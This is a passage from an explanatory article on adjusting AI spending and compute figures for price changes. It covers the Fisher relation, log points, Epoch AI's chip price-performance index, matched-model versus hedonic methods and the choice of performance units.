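# Adjusting AI spending, compute and capability figures for changes in the price of compute

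## Nominal and real growth, and the Fisher relation

People usually report the scale of artificial intelligence as money spent on chips, data centres or training a model. But the price of computing power changes, so a billion dollars in 2025 did not buy the same amount of computation as a billion dollars in 2023. To find out how much more computation or capability the industry acquired, we first have to adjust the dollar figures for the price change. Economists routinely do this with wages, national income and interest rates. The arithmetic is the same for AI, but the growth rates are so large that shortcuts which are harmless elsewhere give badly wrong answers.

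Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that US spending on AI compute rose 142.3%, from $90.46 billion in 2024 to $219.17 billion in 2025. They estimate that the physical amount of computing, measured in H100-equivalents, rose 213.9% over the same year. One H100-equivalent is the output of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Spending grew more slowly than the amount of computing because a unit of computing cost about 23% less in 2025 than in 2024.

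The 142.3% is a nominal figure, meaning a money amount or growth rate that isn't corrected for price changes. The 213.9% is a real figure, which measures a quantity. Converting a nominal figure to a real one requires a price index, a series that tracks the price of a good or basket of goods relative to a starting period, usually set at 100. A price index used as the divisor in this conversion is called a deflator.

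If an hour on a rented chip costs $4 one year and $3 the next, the price index falls from 100 to 75. A firm that spends $4 million in the first year and $9.6 million in the second has raised its nominal spending by 140%. Dividing the $9.6 million by 0.75 gives $12.8 million at first-year prices, which is 3.2 times the first year's spending, a real rise of 220%. Counting hours gives the same result, since the firm rented 1 million hours in the first year and 3.2 million in the second.

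The two routes agree because the value of a purchase is its price times its quantity. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter for the 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts, writes this as v = p × q and gives an example: if prices rise 5% and volumes 8%, values rise by 1.05 × 1.08 = 1.134, or 13.4%. The identity holds for a single uniform good, but with many goods it holds exactly only if the weights match. A price index that keeps the earlier period's basket (a Laspeyres index) must be paired with a volume index that values both periods' quantities at the later period's prices (a Paasche index), or a Paasche price index with a Laspeyres volume index.

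### The exact relation and the shortcut

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns loans. A lender who puts out $100 for a year at 5% gets back $105. If prices have risen 2% in the meantime, that $105 buys what $102.94 would have bought at the start. The lender's real return is 2.94%. In general,

(1 + nominal rate) = (1 + real rate) × (1 + inflation rate).

This is the Fisher relation, named after the American economist Irving Fisher, who worked it out in *Appreciation and Interest* (1896). With n for the nominal rate, r for the real rate and π for inflation, multiplying out gives n = r + π + rπ. Most people drop the last term and subtract inflation from the nominal rate, so a 5% nominal rate with 2% inflation gives a real rate of 3%. The error is rπ, here about 0.06 of a percentage point, which is too small to matter for a mortgage.

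A Boston pamphlet of 1740 argued that a lender who wanted 6% in a year when silver rose 22% against paper money had to charge 28%. Fisher corrected the figure to 29.32%, since 1.06 × 1.22 = 1.2932. *The Early History of the Real/Nominal Interest Rate Relationship* (Humphrey, 1983) identifies the pamphlet's author, whose name Fisher didn't know, as the physician William Douglass. Douglass had compensated the lender for the principal's loss of value but not for the interest's.

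A second mistake, easier to make with compute than with money, is to treat a fall in a good's price and the resulting rise in what a dollar buys as the same percentage. In Fisher's illustration, wheat drops from $1.00 to $0.96 a bushel, so wheat loses 4% against gold while gold gains 4⅙% against wheat. Alfred Marshall's example from 1890 shows how the two percentages get confused. As Humphrey reports it, a 5% nominal rate with 10% inflation is a real rate of minus 5½%. That is correct if money loses a tenth of its purchasing power, which takes a price rise of 11.1%. If the price index rises by 10%, the real rate is about minus 4.5%.

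The gap is wider for AI chips. A 25% fall in the price of compute is a 33% rise in price-performance, the computing performance a dollar buys. Dividing the growth in spending by the change in price (2.4 / 0.75) or multiplying it by the change in price-performance (2.4 × 1.333) gives the correct growth in quantity, a factor of 3.2. Treating a 25% fall in price as a 25% gain in price-performance gives 2.4 × 1.25 = 3.0, which understates growth by 20 percentage points.

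### Why subtraction fails for AI

For the firm that raised its spending by 140% while the price of compute fell 25%, subtraction gives real growth of 140 − (−25) = 165%, but the true figure is 220%. The 55-point gap is the size of the product term, 220% × 25%. This term is only a few ten-thousandths when r and π are both a few hundredths, but with r at 2.2 and a 25% price fall, it is larger than the price change itself.

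Subtraction also understates real growth in the 2025 estimates for the United States. It turns 142.3% growth in spending and a 22.8% fall in price into 165% real growth, but Korinek and McKelvey report 213.9%. The price fall is derived from their figures for spending growth and real growth. They calculate spending by multiplying chip-hours by rental rates, and they hold the rate for each type of chip constant over time, so the price fall comes entirely from the move to newer chips that do more work per rental dollar. If rents on existing chips also fell during the year, true spending was lower than $219 billion and the true price fall was steeper. The estimate of physical compute would not change, because it does not depend on rents.

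A more basic defect of subtraction is that a price decline can never add more than 100 percentage points to the calculated growth in quantity, because no price can fall by more than 100%. But a dollar buys ten times as much after a 90% price decline, and a hundred times as much after a 99% decline.

Logarithms solve this problem because they turn products into sums. The blog post *What is a log point?* (2025) defines a change in log points as 100 × ln(new/old), where ln is the natural logarithm. Small changes are nearly the same in log points and percentages. For example, a rise from 100 to 101 is 1%, or 0.995 log points. The two measures diverge for large changes, where only log points can be added to give the correct total.

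| | Spending or nominal rate | Price | Quantity or real rate | Subtracting percentages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan at 5%, inflation 2% | +5% (4.9 log points) | +2% (2.0) | +2.94% (2.9) | +3% |
| Worked example | +140% (87.5) | −25% (−28.8) | +220% (116.3) | +165% |
| US AI compute in 2025, from Korinek and McKelvey | +142.3% (88.5) | −22.8% (−25.9) | +213.9% (114.4) | +165% |

In every row, the log points for spending minus those for price equal the log points for quantity. Log points can also be added across years. US spending on AI compute rose 145.0% in 2024 and 142.3% in 2025, or 89.6 and 88.5 log points. These sum to 178.1 log points, a factor of 5.94, which matches the actual two-year rise of 494%. Adding the two percentages would give only 287%.

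Log changes are also symmetric. If a price doubles and then halves, it rises 100% and falls 50%, which looks like a net gain, but in log points it rises 69.3 and falls 69.3. Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980) proved in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* that no other measure of relative change is both symmetric and additive, once its scale agrees with ordinary percentages for small changes. Few people have an intuitive sense of log points, though. A fall of 51 log points is a fall of 40%, and a rise of 116 is slightly more than a tripling, so it helps to calculate in logs and then convert the result back.

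### Expected and realised price changes

The Fisher relation can use either expected or actual inflation. A lender signing a contract in January can only use the inflation expected over the coming year, which gives the ex ante real rate. In December the lender can use the inflation that occurred, which gives the ex post real rate. The two rates are equal only if the forecast was right.

Fisher began his analysis by noting that a contract can allow for a price change only if both sides foresee it. Henry Thornton, a British banker writing during the Napoleonic wars, had already calculated an ex post real interest rate. As Humphrey recounts it, a man who borrowed at 5% in 1800 and repaid in 1810, while prices rose 2 to 3% a year, had really paid only 2 to 3%. An unexpected fall in prices can ruin borrowers. Fisher calculated that the purchasing power of a dollar rose 53% between 1929 and 1932,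 so repaying a $100 debt from 1929 took goods that had once cost $153, before any interest.

An AI budget works the same way. A company that plans to raise its spending on compute by 140%, and expects the price to fall 25%, is planning for 220% more compute. If the price rises 10% instead, it gets 118% more. If the price falls 40%, it gets 300% more. The company commits the same number of dollars in all three cases, and when it signs, that is the only figure it knows for certain.

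### How far the analogy with interest rates goes

Laidler's *The Fisher Relation in the Great Depression and the Great Recession* separates two ideas that go by Fisher's name, the Fisher distinction and the Fisher effect. Only the distinction carries over to AI. It is the arithmetic that separates a nominal rate from a real one, whether past, present or future. The effect is the behavioural hypothesis that markets raise and lower nominal interest rates with expected inflation, usually one for one, so that the real rate stays the same.

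The distinction also applies to compute, with the same algebra, if n is the growth of spending, π the change in the price of compute and r the growth in the quantity bought. In one respect, real growth is easier to check for compute than for a loan. A lender's real return is measured in a hypothetical basket of goods that the lender may never buy, whereas compute is a physical quantity that researchers can estimate without using prices. Korinek and McKelvey estimate it from electricity use and the characteristics of the installed chips, and cross-check the result against chip sales. Such data can therefore reveal errors in a deflator for compute.

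Humphrey explains the Fisher effect by arbitrage. Someone with money can lend it or buy real capital. If expected inflation makes lending the worse deal, people lend less and seek to borrow more until the nominal rate has risen enough to make the two returns equal. In practice, the adjustment was poor. Laidler quotes Fisher's conclusion in 1930, after decades of work on the data, that interest rates responded to prices with a lag of years, mostly through business profits, and with "very little direct and conscious adjustment through foresight".

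AI budgets have no mechanism like the one behind the Fisher relation. No lender demands compensation when the price of compute changes, and no arbitrage holds the growth of real compute at a particular rate. If companies bought a fixed quantity of compute whatever its price, a 23% fall in price would have cut US spending by 23% in 2025, but spending more than doubled. Cheaper compute can lead a firm to spend less, the same or much more, depending on what it thinks the extra computation is worth.

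A company's capital budget can rise because prices have risen or because the company plans to buy more, and a chart of nominal spending doesn't distinguish the two. In July 2026 Amazon raised its capital spending plan for the year by roughly $20 billion, to $220 billion, and attributed the increase to the cost of memory, according to *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion* (Chen, 2026). If that explanation is complete, the revised plan buys the same amount as the old one at a 10% higher price, so the real increase is zero. A week earlier Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion. *Google raises capex outlook as compute demand stays tight, boosting Foxconn* (Tu, 2026) reports that the company said compute was still in short supply, with demand outpacing investment. This suggests that Alphabet decided to buy more, although shortages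 also tend to raise prices, so some of the increase may reflect higher prices.

### Price, quantity and efficiency

Discussions of "real progress" in AI tend to conflate three changes: how much prices changed, how much more people bought, and how much more each unit achieved. A deflator measures the change in prices, and dividing spending by it shows the change in quantity. The third change is a change in efficiency. In AI, much of it comes from algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

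Korinek and McKelvey's figures allow a rough breakdown of growth in inference, the running of finished models to answer users' requests. They estimate that the price of inference at a given level of benchmark performance falls about 94% a year, so that a dollar buys roughly 16 times as much, and that the real volume of inference output grew about 39-fold a year. Subtracting the price change from the growth in spending would give real growth of only 236%, little more than a tripling. The 2025 growth comes to about 366 log points, of which higher spending accounts for 88 and cheaper computing for 26. The remaining 250 or so come from getting more output of a given standard out of each unit of computing.

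The accuracy of the split depends on its assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey had little data on how companies divide their compute between inference and training, so they assumed roughly half each. They also assumed that sellers' profit margins stayed about the same. They acknowledge that the benchmarks that define "a given standard" may not track economic value. The three parts are still different in kind, even if the estimate of one is wrong.

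Deflation removes price changes from a figure but leaves in the growth of real resources. If a laboratory buys 3.2 times as much compute and then trains a better model, the 3.2 is already adjusted for price, but it still reflects more chips, more electricity and a larger budget. The improvement can be "real" in this sense even if the laboratory has become no better at turning compute into capability. To find out whether it has, an analyst must hold the quantity of compute fixed as well as its price, which is harder and requires data on what the models can do.

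The choice of unit determines whether the quantity includes efficiency gains. The European Union's *Handbook on prices and volume measures in national accounts* (2016) says statisticians should record changes in quality as changes in volume, never price. If the unit is a single arithmetic operation, a better algorithm changes neither the price nor the quantity, and efficiency remains a separate factor. If the unit is an answer of a given quality, a better algorithm lowers the price per answer, and the quantity includes the efficiency gain. This is how 142% growth in spending becomes 214% growth in compute and 39-fold growth in inference output, and none of these figures is a correction of the others.

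### Which prices to divide by

Analysts can choose from four main deflators. A general price index, such as a consumer price index, converts AI spending into the other goods the same money could have bought. A hardware index tracks the price of chips or servers of constant quality, and dividing spending by it gives the amount of equipment bought. An operations index tracks the cost of carrying out one FLOP (a floating-point operation, the usual unit for counting computation), and dividing by it gives the amount of computing done. A capability deflator tracks the price of AI output at a fixed level of measured capability.

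The result depends on which good is chosen and how quality is held constant. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability-adjusted index of the list prices that companies charge for access to text and code models. It fell by 51 log points a year, or about 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 11 to 89 log points. Matched-model methods, which follow the price of each unchanged model, showed a fall of only 7 log points a year. Korinek and McKelvey use a much faster decline of 94% a year, which follows the cheapest model in each performance tier. Fisher recognized a version of this problem in 1896, when he called the words "real" and "nominal" inadequate because every good has its own rate of interest.

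Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) is a widely used series that charts corporate investment in AI since 2013, adjusted for inflation. According to its note, Our World in Data wanted to measure volume, which would require the prices of the specific goods and services that the investments paid for. The cost of some crucial AI technology has fallen quickly, but no comprehensive index of those prices exists, so Our World in Data used the US consumer price index. The adjusted series therefore measures opportunity cost, the size of these investments relative to whatever else the money could have bought, and not how much AI they bought.

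National accountants have separate words for the two results. The European Union's handbook uses "volume" for a value divided by the prices of the goods in question, and says that people often call a value "real" when it has been divided by the price of a general basket. Our World in Data's series is real in that sense, but it does not measure volume. The consumer price index is the right deflator for comparing AI investment with other uses of money, but the wrong one for estimating how much computing the money bought. For that purpose it probably adjusts the figures in the wrong direction, because it lowers later figures relative to earlier ones, while the falling price of compute calls for raising them.

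A better price index would not fully solve the problem for this series. The series covers mergers and acquisitions, private investment, public share offerings and minority stakes, but leaves out companies' internal spending on research and infrastructure. When one company buys another, it pays the previous owners for their shares. The deal involves no quantity of chips or computation that could serve as q in v = p × q, so deflating the payment by a chip price would give an amount of compute that nobody bought. Money raised by issuing new shares may pay for compute, but also for salaries and offices, each with its own price.

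An earlier version of the same note accompanies a different chart, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which shows the performance of AI chips in FLOP/s (operations per second) per inflation-adjusted dollar. In that chart, the consumer price index converts the price of computing into a price relative to everything else consumers buy. That is a sensible thing to plot, but if the series is used as a deflator, it needs to be paired with inflation-adjusted spending. Current spending needs price-performance per current dollar. In the worked example, with consumer prices rising 3%, either consistent pairing gives 220% growth in compute, while multiplying current spending by inflation-adjusted price-performance gives 230%. The error compounds, so after ten years of 3% inflation the mixed calculation overstates the growth in compute by about a third.

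## Building a price index for AI chips

Our World in Data used consumer prices because no comprehensive index of AI prices exists, but better data is available for chips alone. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware and models, published a quarterly series for 2023 to 2025 showing how much computing performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought. That amount grew by about 49% a year, so the price of a unit of performance fell by about a third each year (1 / 1.49 = 0.67).

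### From a list of chips to a trend

Epoch AI starts with the 24 chips for which it has both sales and price data. Most are from Nvidia, AMD and Google, with a few from Huawei, Amazon and the Chinese firm Cambricon. It leaves out chips that its sales database doesn't track, including those from Cerebras and Groq and the in-house designs of Microsoft and Meta. It counts chips when they are sold, though some may sit in a warehouse for months before being used.

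The next step is to choose a unit of performance. Most chips can do roughly twice as many operations a second when the numbers they work on are half as long. Epoch AI therefore multiplies peak operations per second by the length of each number in bits, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers. This measure is called Total Processing Performance, or TPP. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Either way, its TPP is about 15,800 trillion bit-operations a second.

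The next step, finding prices, is the hardest because most AI chips have no public list price. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Epoch AI draws on reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. It assigns each chip a single price for the whole period, except the H100, which falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. All prices are for the chip module, without the rest of the server.

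The formula for a quarter is

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold),

where Σ means adding up over all the chips. This is total performance sold divided by total spending, or equivalently an average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending. Sales estimates are rough. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's A100 sales in the first quarter of 2022, for example, at about 148,000 units, with a 90% range from 113,000 to 191,000. But if every chip's sales are too high by the same percentage, the error cancels out, and only mistakes about the mix of chips affect the result.

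Epoch AI also uses the consumer price index to convert each quarter's spending into late-2025 dollars. This raises the annual growth in performance per dollar from 45% to 49%. A 2023 dollar was worth more than a 2025 dollar, so the conversion increases earlier spending and lowers the performance per dollar that growth is measured from.

Finally, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly values. The slope gives the 49%, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. The interval comes from bootstrap resampling, or refitting the line to many random redraws of the data. It reflects how much the quarterly values scatter around the line, but not errors that affect every quarter, such as using the wrong unit or a price that is wrong throughout.

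Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. It rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then doubled in the following year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300). In the last quarter of 2025 it rose only 2.5%. The estimated growth rate therefore depends heavily on the dates chosen. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives 40% a year, while starting from the end of 2023 gives 61%. The unevenness also makes 49% a poor forecast for any particular year.

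### A worked example

Readers can redo the calculation with Epoch AI's published table, which lists each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. A score of 2 means twice the performance per dollar. Multiplying the score by spending gives computing power in billions of dollars' worth of H100s.

| Chip | Score, Q4 2023 | Spending ($bn) | Computing power | Score, Q4 2025 | Spending ($bn) | Computing power |
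| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.12 | – | – | – |
| H100/H200 | 0.82 | 13.38 | 10.97 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GB200 | – | – | – | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.30 |
| GB300 | – | – | – | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.63 |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | – | – | – | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.87 |
| TPU v6e (Google) | – | – | – | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| Other | 1.43 | 1.95 | 2.79 | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.78 |
| All chips | 0.895 | 15.52 | 13.88 | 2.325 | 60.12 | 139.77 |

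At $26,000 per H100, computing power sold rose 10.1-fold, from about 530,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2023 to 5.4 million two years later. Spending rose 3.87-fold and performance per dollar 2.60-fold. Of the 231 log points of growth, higher spending contributed 135 (about 59%) and better performance per dollar contributed 96 (about 41%).

This split gives price a much bigger role than Korinek and McKelvey's estimates do. They attribute only 26 of the 114 log points of growth in US compute in 2025 to cheaper computing. Epoch AI's table shows almost the same total growth for chips sold worldwide in 2025 compared with 2024, about 114 log points, but 65 of them come from better performance per dollar. The close match in the totals is partly luck, since the two estimates cover different places and different things. The difference in the split makes sense because Korinek and McKelvey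 price all the chips in use, including those bought years earlier, while Epoch AI prices only new ones. A much better chip can take over new sales within a year but takes longer to dominate the installed stock. The index for new chips is therefore suitable for deflating a year's chip purchases, but not the cost of running everything already installed.

### Following the same chip

A price index that followed only the H100 would ignore the gains from new chips. The H100's score rose 22% over the two years, from 0.82 to 1.00. The price cut from $30,000 to $26,000 alone would have raised it by about 15%, and general inflation accounts for the rest. Adjusted with this index, the 3.87-fold rise in spending would imply only a 4.7-fold rise in computing power. That estimate would leave out more than half of the computing power sold at the end of 2025.

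A matched-model index, the standard tool of price statistics, tracks the prices of unchanged products. Statisticians compare each product's price in one period with its price in the next, average the changes, and link the periods into a chain. They don't have to decide how much better one product is than another, because every comparison is between identical products. A new chip enters the index once it has prices in two periods, and from then on only its price changes count. When the GB200 first appeared in late 2024, it scored 1.72 while the H100 scored 0.90, but a matched-model index never records that jump.

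The method shows a gain of about 15% over the two years when applied to every chip in Epoch AI's table, with each chip weighted by its average share of spending in adjacent quarters. This is less than the H100's 22% because the H100 is the only chip whose dollar price Epoch AI changes over time, so the gain from the other chips comes only from general inflation. Better data on price cuts would probably raise the figure, but it would have to increase roughly tenfold to reach 160%.

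A matched-model index can work well for a fast-changing product if competition forces sellers to cut the prices of old models as soon as something better appears. To match the GB300 on bit-operations per dollar, the H100 would have had to fall to about $11,000. The H100's price did not fall that far. Epoch AI puts it at $26,000. The price barely moved while buyers switched to newer chips, and spending on the H100 and its successor, the H200, dropped from 86% of the total to 1%, so the improvement shows up in which chips people bought.

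Economists faced the same problem with mainframe computers. In 1967 Gregory Chow, then at IBM, used regression to relate a computer's rent to its multiplication speed, memory size and memory access time. That let him estimate how rents changed for a machine of fixed quality, even though the machines kept changing. An index built this way is called hedonic, a name that dates from work on car prices in the 1930s. In the mid-1980s IBM economists and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis developed hedonic indexes for computers, which the Bureau brought into the national accounts.

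For AI chips, a simple hedonic regression would be

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + c × ln(memory) + d(year).

The coefficients b and c measure how much more buyers pay for a faster chip and for one with more memory. The term d(year) measures the change in price for a chip whose characteristics stay the same. Epoch AI's method is equivalent to setting b to 1 and c to 0, so a chip with twice the performance counts as twice the quantity, regardless of its memory.

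Estimating what a GB300 would have cost in 2023, if someone had been able to make one, shows how much b matters. The GB300 has about 3.8 times the bit-operations of an H100, and Epoch AI's scores imply that it sold for around $42,000 in 2025.

- If b is 1, the 2023 price would have been 3.8 × $30,000, or about $114,000. Performance per dollar then rose 2.7-fold by 2025, before correcting for general inflation.
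- In 2023 an H100 had about 3.2 times the performance of an A100 and cost about 2.5 times as much, which makes b about 0.8. The GB300 would then have cost about $87,000, and the gain is 2.1-fold.
- In 2025 a GB300 cost only about 1.6 times as much as an H100, which makes b about 0.36. The GB300 would then have cost about $48,000, and the gain is just 15%, the same as the H100's own price cut.

Two chips are far too few for a real regression. The A100 made up only about 1% of spending in the last quarter of 2023, as did the H100 in the last quarter of 2025, so their prices are weak evidence of what buyers thought performance was worth. This matters most for the 15% figure, which assumes the H100 was still a reasonable purchase at $26,000. A larger regression would help, but with 24 chips from a handful of sellers, and with speed and memory usually improving together, it would be hard to separate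 the value of speed from the value of memory.

The gap between matched-model and quality-adjusted indexes also appears in the prices of AI services. In the September 2026 version of Zhu's paper, quality-adjusted prices fall 73 log points a year and matched-model prices fall 10. Both figures are larger than the 51 and 7 quoted earlier, but in each pair the matched-model index misses about six-sevenths of the quality-adjusted fall.

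### What counts as performance

The choice of unit can change a price index even more than the choice of index method. Our World in Data's chart of performance per dollar uses peak speed on 32-bit numbers, although modern AI training mostly uses shorter ones. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second and each Blackwell GPU in a GB200 at about 80 trillion. The Blackwell GPU is about a fifth faster by this measure, but Epoch AI's scores imply that it costs about 40% more. The move to Blackwell therefore made 32-bit computing more expensive, because Nvidia used the extra circuitry for shorter numbers.

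TPP avoids this problem, but a chip's TPP can depend on the precision at which the analyst rates it. The GB300 can do about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second but only about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations, so its TPP is 50% higher at 4 bits. Epoch AI appears to use the 4-bit rating. It puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which is closer to the 4-bit result of about 177 times than to the 8-bit result of 118. Rated at 8 bits, the GB300 would score about 1.55, below the GB200's 1.76. If every other chip keeps its score, the two-year gain in performance per dollar shrinks from 2.6-fold to about 2.1-fold. Companies that run models in 4-bit arithmetic get the larger gain, but the lower figure is more appropriate for those that train in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

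TPP also leaves out memory. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory is idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly. The chip can read the parameters once to produce tokens for many users, but only if it has enough memory to store all their conversations. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the speed of the connections between chips matters too.

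This omission can hide improvements in chip quality, as the H200 shows. Sales data combine the H100 and H200, and Epoch AI assigns both chips the H100's specifications and price. In a separate estimate of memory shipments, Epoch AI notes that the H200 has 76% more memory and estimates that it grew from about 5% of combined sales in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% by the first quarter of 2025. Over those months the typical buyer in this category began to get a substantially better chip, but the price index records no change in quality.

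Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison of AI chips. The resulting Inference Performance Index estimates how much work a chip can do when it runs AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although the GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. Part of the advantage comes from connecting more GPUs together. The index gives a GB300 in a rack of 72 connected GPUs about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of a system that connects the same generation of chips in groups of eight.

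In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all chips sold to date and found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The same chips' capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Spending on the chips is the same under both measures, so the whole difference is in the price of capacity. Agentic capacity per dollar grew 1.77 times as much as 8-bit operations per dollar (4.6 / 2.6), or 57 log points more. That gap is larger than a typical year's growth in Epoch AI's index, which is about 40 log points.

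The price, though, has to cover the same equipment as the performance figure. Some of the 25-fold gain per chip depends on the rack's networking, which a module price leaves out. If a GB300 module costs 1.6 times as much as an H100, dividing the 25-fold gain by that ratio would therefore give a misleading gain per dollar of about 15-fold.

Li's index is also a model of what chips should be able to do. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measures delivered performance by replaying real coding-agent sessions and counting how many agents a system can run at once while keeping each one acceptably fast. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in the first results, the GB300 supported 57.5 agents per GPU and the H200 supported 1.4. The ratio is 41, even though the H200 is better for this work than the H100 in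 Li's comparison. A speed requirement can exaggerate such differences, because a chip that barely meets it can run very few agents at once and might run many more if the requirement were slightly looser.

A chip's delivered performance can be expressed as one number only if the conditions are fixed. Nexithon Technologies cites results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced about 48,900 tokens a second in total, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 in total, or 161 for each user. Total output was 61 times higher with 1,536 requests, but which case describes the system's performance depends on how long users are willing to wait.

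Software makes delivered performance even harder to use in a price index. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) write in *InferenceMAX* that hardware improves in yearly steps while software improves every day. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA and Nebius added shared storage to an eight-GPU server so that it could reuse earlier context, and its output per GPU-hour rose 3.7-fold. An index of delivered performance would show such gains as a fall in the price of compute, even for chips bought a year earlier. With an index of peak performance, the analyst would count them in the efficiency term instead. Either approach is fine as long as the analyst doesn't count the same software improvement in both the price index and the efficiency term.

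Peak operations are probably the better unit for the cost of training a model, because researchers usually measure training runs in operations. They are a poor guide to the cost of serving agents, where Li's index is closer to what the buyer wants. A company that does both needs two deflators and has to divide its spending between training and serving to apply them.

### Whose price

In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88, Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.38, and Nvidia's GB300 scored 2.33. Much of this gap comes from how Epoch AI sets the prices. Nvidia's price includes its profit margin, which Epoch AI describes as relatively high. Google's and Amazon's prices include manufacturing and their partners' margins, but not the margin the two companies charge when they rent the chips out. These prices presumably also exclude most of the two companies' chip design costs, while Nvidia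 has to recover its own design costs from its customers.

So far, this inconsistency has affected the level of the index much more than its growth. For the Nvidia chips that the table lists separately alone, the average score rises from 0.82 to 2.13 over the two years, a factor of 2.60, which is the same as for all chips. But this may not last. Epoch AI's *AI chips* says that the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom produces and ships doubled in one quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. If buyers had moved another tenth of all spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e at the end of 2025, the index would have risen by 15% with no change in prices. Google and Broadcom have also begun to sell these chips to outside buyers. If Epoch AI uses the prices those buyers pay, the index could fall even though the hardware is the same.

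The index also reflects changes in Nvidia's margin. If competition forced Nvidia to halve its prices, the index would move sharply because a dollar would buy twice as many, even though nobody had become better at making chips. The index is therefore right for working out how much computing a budget bought, but production cost would be more useful for measuring progress in chip technology.

Export controls also affect the average. The H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US limits on sales to China, scored about 0.32. Chinese customers bought it because they couldn't legally buy the H100, so its weight reflects US policy more than buyers' preferences. At its peak, in the first quarter of 2025, the H20 accounted for $4.4 billion of the $42 billion spent, and without it the average score would have been 1.75 instead of 1.60. Its sales had stopped by the end of the year. Removing it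 from both years cuts the improvement from 2024 to 2025 from 91% to about 83%, so part of that year's acceleration came from the end of H20 sales. The two-year comparison in the table isn't affected, because there were no H20 sales in either quarter. For a US company's budget, it makes sense to leave the H20 out.

Using one price per chip is harder to test because data on what customers paid over time is missing. Large customers negotiate discounts, and prices usually fall as a chip ages, which would make the true gain larger than Epoch AI's estimate. Shortages have the opposite effect because some buyers pay well above the usual price. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A fixed price misses both effects, and it would also miss the 2026 rise in component prices if Epoch AI extended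 the series with the same prices.

### Matching the index to the spending

The pairing rule for inflation-adjusted series applies to a chip index too: nominal spending goes with nominal price-performance, and constant-dollar spending with constant-dollar price-performance. Consumer prices rose about 5.5% between the last quarters of 2023 and 2025, so the worked example looks like this:

| Spending growth | Price-performance growth | Growth in computing power |
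| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant dollars, 3.87× | Constant dollars, 2.60× | 10.1× (correct) |
| Nominal, 4.09× | Nominal, 2.46× | 10.1× (correct) |
| Nominal, 4.09× | Constant dollars, 2.60× | 10.6× (too high) |
| Constant dollars, 3.87× | Nominal, 2.46× | 9.5× (too low) |

Company accounts and budgets are almost always in nominal dollars, so the growth rate to use with them is Epoch AI's 45%, not the 49% in its headline.

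Growth rates must also cover the same period before one is divided by another. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists that figure alongside the 49%, but the two cover different periods. The 49% runs from 2023, when performance per dollar was nearly flat, to the end of 2025, while the 2.5-fold figure runs from 2024 into 2026. Dividing one by the other would put growth in real spending on chips at 68% a year. In the worked example, which uses the same two quarters throughout, spending grew by 97% a year.

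The index should also cover the same goods as the spending it adjusts. A company's capital budget pays for chips, but also for buildings, power equipment and networking, which have not become a third cheaper every year. Suppose a company doubles its budget from $10 billion to $20 billion in current dollars and spends 60% of it on chips in both years. If the chips' nominal price-performance rises 45%, the chip spending buys 2.9 times as much computing power. Applying the 45% to the whole budget would imply that the company also bought 2.9 times as much of everything else. If the prices of those other goods haven't changed, it bought only twice as much of them, and the whole budget grew about 2.5-fold in real terms, measured at first-year prices.

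## Splitting the growth of training compute into spending and price

A developer that trains a model pays for servers, networking and electricity as well as chips. It ties up the chips for only a few months of their working lives, and it gets much less from them than their rated speed. To deflate the cost of a training run, an analyst therefore needs the price of the computation that the run performs:

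training compute = cost of the run × computation per dollar.

Training compute, the total number of FLOP in a run, equals spending on the run multiplied by computation per dollar, which is the inverse of the price of a FLOP. This holds by definition for every run, so the growth factors of spending and computation per dollar multiply to give the growth factor of training compute, and their growth in log points adds.

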